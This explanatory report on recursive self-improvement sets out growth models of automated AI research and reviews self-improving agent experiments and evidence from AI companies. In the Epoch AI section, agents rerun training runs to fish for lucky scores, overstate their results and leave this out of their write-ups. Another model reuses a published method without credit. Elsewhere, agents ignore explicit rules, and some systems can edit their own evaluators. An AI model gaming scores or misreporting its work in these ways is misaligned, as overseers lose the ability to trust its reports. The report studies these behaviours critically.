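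Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. If the standard is success on 95 percent of tasks, a system that only just meets it will fail once the tasks it cannot do become slightly more common. Any pass mark has this problem, but it matters more when a rule depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

### A growth model of automated research

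Most models of broad RSI adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. A common version is

g = c × L^a × A^(−b)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, g is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of their work overlaps. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If b is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless the workforce grows.

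While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a−b). This rate rises over time if a is greater than b, that is, if r = a/b is above 1.

The table works through two cases with a = 0.6, and supposes that the first doubling takes a year.

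| | b = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | b = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 31 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In both cases AI does all the research and every version is better than the one before, but progress accelerates only in the case where r is 1.2. The ability to design a better machine is therefore not enough to produce the intelligence explosion Good described.

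When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall. Genewein and colleagues expect growth of this kind to follow an S-shaped curve, because frictions in finite systems usually slow it long before it approaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow growth in AI research.

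How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between a and b, so their ratio, r, is not enough to determine it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use values of 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If a were 0.6 and r stayed the same, reaching that speed would take about three years.

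A value of 1.40 for a is also surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that doubling research effort can at most double the pace.

### Published estimates of r

If research labour and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In logarithmic terms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

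Tadepalli compares this figure with other published estimates, including those from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
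| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI on a fixed set of tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five estimates have central values above 1, but only one has a range entirely above 1. Several of the estimates also use the same model and similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews the work of Erdil and colleagues and concludes that hyperbolic growth in software, which would reach infinity in a finite time, is plausible but unproven.

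Research labour is difficult to measure. Ho and Whitfill count published papers, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a great deal to work on computer vision. They also measure OpenAI's staff and computing power, but OpenAI draws on academic research too. Including academia might raise the estimates, because its staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

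Other problems probably make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on larger computers, and that progress would slow if the supply of computers stopped growing. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

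The model also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. If quality matters this much, a more capable AI could help more than its efficiency suggests, and the estimate of r could be too low. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could instead lower the estimate.

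### The supply of computers for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for the other third. In the simplest formula with those shares, increasing labour alone has a third of the effect of increasing both, so they divide their estimates of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. All their central estimates are then below 1, though the top of the range for language models would still be just above it.

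One of the main points of disagreement is how far labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one version, labour could largely replace computing power. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, laboratories needed both in nearly fixed proportions. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

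Software progress could accelerate greatly even if there is a firm limit on its speed. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists often use for inputs that cannot fully replace each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 12 days, which would leave governments very little time to respond.

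### Work that still needs people

If a tenth of a research project needs people and cannot overlap with the rest, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the project only tenfold. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick apples only up to a certain height. More robots clear the low branches sooner but can't reach the high ones.

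Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Acceleration continues only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

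Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The capability estimate relies on the strong assumption that tasks that take a skilled person longer are harder for AI. Tadepalli infers from 96 tasks that each time AI doubles the length of task it can do, it automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But a decision about which line of research to abandon may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If research depends heavily on such decisions, capability could be the tighter limit.

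### Diminishing returns and Naam's objection

In 2014 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that self-improving superhuman organisations already exist. Intel, for example, combines the abilities of tens of thousands of people with powerful computers and uses its chips to design better ones. Progress in chips was fast but not explosive.

Naam also suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow faster than the designer's ability. If a mind *n* times as capable takes *n*² times as much design work, an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as capable as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as capable as the AI that designed it.

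One reply is that the AI could build on its own design instead of starting from nothing, and could work for longer than the original team. In the growth model, Naam's assumption corresponds to a = 1 and b = 2, so r is 0.5. The AI would keep improving, but each doubling would take twice as long as the last. All the central estimates in the table are above 0.5, although two of the ranges extend below it. Naam's example therefore probably overstates how quickly research gets harder, but he may still be right that there will be no explosion.

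The comparison with Intel also has limits. Chan and colleagues agree that better chips have long helped engineers design the next ones, but they think AI could take over more of the work. Intel's computers sped up parts of a process that people still ran. Intel's history is therefore good evidence that a partial feedback loop need not lead to explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about a loop that runs without people.

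Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a more recent sceptical case. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models will become central to their own development but expects friction to grow with scale, so that adding agents and computers brings more waste and repetition. In the growth model, that would mean a low value of a. Chan and colleagues instead use 1.40, which implies that adding researchers makes each of them more productive. Lambert's account seems more realistic for a laboratory that suddenly gains a million researchers, a situation far outside the data behind any of these estimates.

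### Training time and physical supply chains

The growth model sets no minimum length for an improvement cycle. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about 15 days. Yet they note that training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep that pace, the AI researchers would have to make most of their gains without full training runs, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training much faster. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much improvement these methods could produce.

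In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which he thinks others have neglected. Progress could therefore speed up dramatically even if each loop always took a few days.

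Most of these models hold the number of computers fixed, since chip factories and data centres take years to build. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of about 1.5, greater investment a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms a factor of 3. If the supply of hardware stopped growing, only the factor of 3 from better algorithms would remain, so automated research would have to speed up software progress considerably to restore the present rate.

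Hardware can also be part of a slower feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, which help produce more capable AI. This could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it would depend on electricity, construction and public consent. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

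METR's July note, by two of that paper's co-authors, reviews similar reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. The two researchers do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### A rough test of whether AI has passed the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their condition is

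(return to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from more efficient software) > 1

Epoch AI's index serves as the measure of capability. Available data suggest values of about 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the last term in the condition. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

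The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, that is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI did not reach the threshold during this period.

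That conclusion is fragile. If the return to research were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average. If all of the gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent, which is above the original threshold too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and METR's note calls the calibration "very loose".

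The condition includes only the abilities that AI uses to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities, and not the "broad" capabilities that raise economic output. Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI remained mediocre at much of the economy's work, and a company could achieve RSI well before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, mainly in fields with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics.

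An acceleration could also be brief if AI is good at only some parts of AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts". At first, a growth spurt might look just like an intelligence explosion.

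### Is self-modification the wrong thing to watch?

The growth model does not require a program that changes itself. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI research could become fully automated without any self-transforming agent. One AI service might propose new designs, while others wrote the code, ran the training or tested the results. Together, they would produce better services, but none would need to understand or rewrite itself, or pursue goals beyond its own task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar view and includes human researchers as a possible part of the loop.

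If Drexler is right, a rule that covers only self-modifying systems would not cover the process most likely to speed up AI. His account is more reassuring than Good's in one respect, because people could inspect the work as it passed from one service to the next. But he showed only that companies could automate research this way. A company racing competitors might find that inspections slow it down, or that a single agent in charge of the whole process works better.

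The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much to popularise RSI, raises a different objection. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) says that people might "fumble their way" to extremely powerful AI before it does much self-improvement. The first such system might master advanced technology, and become catastrophically dangerous, while its own workings were still too complicated for it to understand and improve. Someone who watched only for RSI would then miss the danger.

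Soares and Bensinger still consider the argument for RSI sound. They say MIRI used it mainly to show that AI could far exceed human ability, at a time when many people denied this. A commenter disputes that history, pointing out that MIRI, under its earlier name, had planned to build a self-improving "seed AI". The dispute doesn't affect the claim that great power could come before RSI.

The evidence for this objection includes AlphaZero, which Genewein and colleagues count as a case of recursive improvement because it produced its own training data. AlphaZero therefore supports the claim that AI can become very strong without rewriting its code, but not that it can do so without any feedback loop. The objection is strongest against narrow RSI. It is weaker against automated research, since AI can help build its successor without understanding how its own mind works, just as human researchers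 build AI without understanding how theirs work.

### The measurements that the models call for

In the models, AI progress accelerates by itself only if research does not get harder too quickly, AI can take over nearly all of the work, and experiments do not need ever more computing power. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question that further mathematics cannot answer.

The models do indicate which facts matter most. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because almost no public data exists on the last of these.

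Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments to collecting more historical data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than the pessimistic estimates imply. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones, but only a few organisations could afford to do that at the scale of the largest models.

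## Experiments with AI that improves itself or does AI research

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a small version of the transfer test that Ho and Whitfill call for. He let an AI agent adjust the training program of a small language model for about two days. Towards AI, a technology publication, reports that the agent found about 20 changes that improved a 12-layer model and also worked on a 24-layer one. Together the changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest ones.

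Karpathy's agent could work alone because a program measured the effect of every change. Other experimenters have let agents rewrite their own code and scored the results automatically, or have given agents research questions whose answers no program can score. So far, agents have done much better at work that a program can score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine would have to prove that a change was an improvement before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their system improves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, write and run code. It begins with one simple agent that can only run commands and edit files, and then goes through 80 rounds like this:

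1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A high score and few offspring raise an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

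After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing Python programs, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, but later versions could work on a few lines at a time. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

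Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad change made every later improvement harder, and the results were worse.

The machine could edit only the software around its language model. The model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and produce a new model, but this would need far more computing power. Even without retraining the model, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent still scored below the leading proprietary ones.

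The gains also carried over to a model and a benchmark that the search had not used. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench sample and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent. The machine had therefore found some generally useful ways to organise a coding agent, though all of this evidence comes from programming.

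### Successors that can change more of themselves

Later systems changed some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. When choosing parents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), favours agents whose descendants do well over agents that score well themselves, since an agent can be good at benchmark tasks but poor at producing better agents. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, without a separate improvement phase. In Hyperagents, the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in more than one field.

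Designers have been more cautious about letting systems change how they are scored. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that improves its own improvement procedure but cannot change the measure of success, because it could otherwise raise its score by editing it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does replace its graders, but it checks each new one against fixed objective or human labels, according to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of 114 studies of self-improving AI. Both systems therefore still depend on a standard that people supplied.

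### AlphaEvolve and faster training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves algorithms rather than its own code. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the models build on the best versions in the next round. The cycle repeats until the user decides to stop paying for it.

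Chen and colleagues count AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made that operation 23 percent faster and shortened the training by 1 percent.

Since Gemini models had proposed the change, this is a real but very small feedback loop in which AI reduced the time needed to train AI. If every later discovery saved another 1 percent, halving the training time would take about 69 of them. Faster training also doesn't make the next model better at finding such savings unless the company uses the saved time to train a more capable model.

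More recent agents have worked directly on training small models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models at a nanoGPT "speedrun", in which the aim is to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Some attempts lasted eight days. The company reported that agents beat its human baseline, but it was not very confident that methods developed this way would be useful for training real models.

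METR (2026) used a similar speedrun when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong performance on the speedrun, but also based on some information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Research also involves choosing a question and deciding what would answer it, which a speedrun doesn't test because both are set in advance.

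### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new idea as well as carry one out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' models had never seen the human method, and the agents had no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat.

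The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model trained on programming problems usually gets a single score for each attempt, which contains little information about where the attempt went wrong. A failed program often also produces an error message, and SDPO uses these messages to give the model much more detailed guidance, without a stronger model as a teacher.

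On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own. Owen and Bye are unsure to what extent this was deliberate cheating. People had to check all of the agents' work, which reduces the time automation would save.

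By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Their results also show that this kind of test soon stops measuring invention, because the published discovery enters the training data of newer models.

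The comparison with SDPO is harsh on the agents because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most ideas that researchers try fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have found nothing as good. The experiment therefore shows that these agents could not match one successful discovery, but not how they compare with an average researcher. Owen and Bye also say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

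### Research questions with no automatic score

Epoch's agents had specific measurements to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no such measure. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of access to AI models, and additional computing credit. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

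Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". Its main advantage is that the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Earlier projects sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Conference reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

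The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. The agents then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

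Poor use of time and money made this worse. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored explicit rules, including limits on the paper's length.

These failures support the worry that a brief judgement can be harder for AI than a long programming task. The agents could handle days of programming but could not tell whether a dataset was good enough to settle the question.

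Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system, and saw nearly all of them again. They have not yet tested Fable 5 or later models this way.

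### Programmers working with AI

AI could speed up research long before it can finish a project alone, if it saves people time. In 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the programmers believed that AI was making them faster. METR (2025) calls the result a snapshot of one setting.

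In a later post about the trial, METR said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than that AI slows programmers down. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which engineers estimate their own gains.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers needed an estimated 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The newcomers needed an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero effect.

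METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because some programmers and tasks never entered the trial. Programmers who rely heavily on AI have the most reason to avoid a study that may forbid it, so those who stayed could be the ones who benefit least from AI. METR thinks AI could save much more time for the programmers and on the tasks that were left out, and it began to redesign the study.

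METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares the two models and doesn't measure how much AI helps overall. The task also probably favoured AI, because a computer could time the result.

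### Where the loop gets its signal

Every loop that improves AI needs some way to decide which changes are better. Chen and colleagues argue that each such loop is therefore a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. The signals in these experiments differ widely:

| Experiment | What the AI produced or changed | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own code | SWE-bench and Polyglot scores |
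| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and programs | A scoring program that the user supplies |
| Karpathy's agent | Training code for a small model | Automatic measurements of training |
| Epoch AI's test | A training method | Measured gains, then checks by people |
| Shadow evaluations | A research paper | AI reviewers, then the human researchers |

Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can use to improve itself, with formal proof checkers as the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. They find that self-improvement is most convincing where the signal is strong. Their ranking is qualitative, but it fits these experiments well. It also fits earlier evidence that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

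A system can supply part of the signal that guides it if something outside its control checks the result. In *SpecForge* (2026), a coding agent writes descriptions of how a program should behave and the tests that score those descriptions. These tests guided the agent almost as well as correct tests would have, because running code produces real errors. Replacing code execution with the model's own judgement did not work.

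An AI judge is a riskier source, since a system can learn which answers the judge rates highly. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's judge accepted more and more of its answers while a hidden test showed no gain in accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of attempts to improve a judge. Four rounds of changes to what its instructions asked for had no effect, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which it wrote its output. The paper recommends reserving AI judges for questions that require understanding meaning, but letting fixed mechanical checks make the final decision.

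A good signal isn't always enough, however. The agents in the shadow evaluations sent their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The human researchers later raised many of the reviewers' objections too, but the agents had mostly responded to them by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

### Why self-modifying agents inherit the faults of benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmark scores to choose which agents would produce new agents, so any fault in the benchmark could affect the next generation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes agents with better coding scores are also better at modifying themselves. They also say that SWE-bench tasks are probably in language models' training data, which is one reason they used a second benchmark, Polyglot.

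A loop can also mistake luck for improvement, and repeated selection makes this problem worse. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no real difference, and scores the original and each changed version once on a noisy test. The second version scored has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. A loop that accepts every new record will therefore accept an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, useless changes.

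The false progress can look substantial. If every version's true success rate is 20 percent and the test has 50 tasks, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The best of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the final version will seem to beat the original by about 14 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the general result and treat it as a reference point. It assumes that the errors are independent, but real loops often reuse the same tasks.

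Luck of this kind cannot explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, where the strongest agents attempted 200 tasks. It may have had more effect on Polyglot. The score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 percent, on the 50 tasks used in the search, but the gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points, almost a third smaller.

Many other studies are open to the same doubt. Of the 114 studies in the review, 90 describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60 percent of these report results on tasks that weren't used to select the system, and only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results properly. In 14 of the 90, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside standard for such changes.

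Researchers are starting to build benchmarks for self-improvement. The OpenRSI Index, still an early preview, gives agents real model-development projects to improve and compares their results with those of the human recipe they started from. A fixed program scores the results. A single run of one sample task takes more than 18,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so few outsiders could afford to repeat a result.

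### What would count as recursion

Self-improvement is recursive only if earlier rounds help later ones improve the system faster. A rising benchmark score doesn't show this, because a fixed procedure could keep making useful changes without getting better at making them. In Karpathy's experiment, for example, an agent improved a small model's training, but the agent itself didn't change.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the procedure that proposes changes the "improver", and describe a "swap test" for whether the improver has got better. Researchers give an improver from an early round and one from a later round copies of the same starting system and the same budget. If the later improver produces better successors, the earlier rounds have made it better at improving AI.

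Comparing improvers fairly requires identical starting systems, because two systems with the same score may not be equally easy to improve. Suppose systems A and B both score zero. An early improver raises A's score by 0.1, and a later improver raises B's by 0.8. The later improver looks eight times as good, but if B is easier to improve, the early one might also have raised B's score by 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved quickly at first and then levelled off, which is good evidence that letting the improver change was useful over a whole run. But they did not run a swap test, and the two runs soon contained different agents, so the comparison cannot show whether the improver was better or the agents were easier to improve. Hyperagents has a similar limitation, because its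 transfer experiment moved the improver together with the agent it had been improving.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. The review finds some related comparison in 23 of them, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets:

- **STOP**, by Zelikman and colleagues, compared an original code-improving program with its self-improved version on the same tasks. The results were mixed.
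- **MetaRSI** made two copies of one system. The original improver added 4.9 points to its copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to the other.
- **Yuan and colleagues** compared an initial and a learned procedure for updating the same skill, and the learned one did better.
- **Lee and colleagues** had two generations of a model improve the same workflows, and the later generation did better.

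Another system, AIDE2, improves the tools and instructions of an automated research loop, but its developers called their own comparison of improvers inconclusive. The count of four is probably one of the review's more reliable figures. An AI assistant did the first round of coding for the whole review and made a fair number of errors, but an independent coder separately assessed all of the improver comparisons. The review could have missed other swap tests because it covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, plus 20 well-known works.

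A swap test compares one improver with another, so unlike most tests of AGI, it needs no human baseline. But its results are only as good as the measure used to score the successors.

Passing the test once would not show that progress will accelerate. MetaRSI's updated improver added 47 percent more than the original, but both started from the same system, so the test left out, by design, the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. In the growth model, that difficulty determines whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. To find out whether the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over many generations and count all the resources used. Two studies in the review compared several generations of improvers from the same start and found that the later ones did better, but neither reported that the generations had equal budgets.

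## What has been observed inside AI companies

Unlike swap tests, AI companies provide evidence from work on real models with full-scale budgets and hundreds of researchers, but there is no identical company working without AI to compare them with. Observers can only compare a company with its own past, and because it also hires people, buys computers and changes its methods every year, the effect of AI is hard to isolate. METR's November pilot avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two models, but only for a single eight-hour task.

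The companies also control the data. Fast progress impresses investors but may alarm regulators, and details of how it happened could help competitors. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic released one set of figures days after filing to go public. Because these motives conflict, readers can't correct for them by assuming every figure is too high.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic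 gave METR free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

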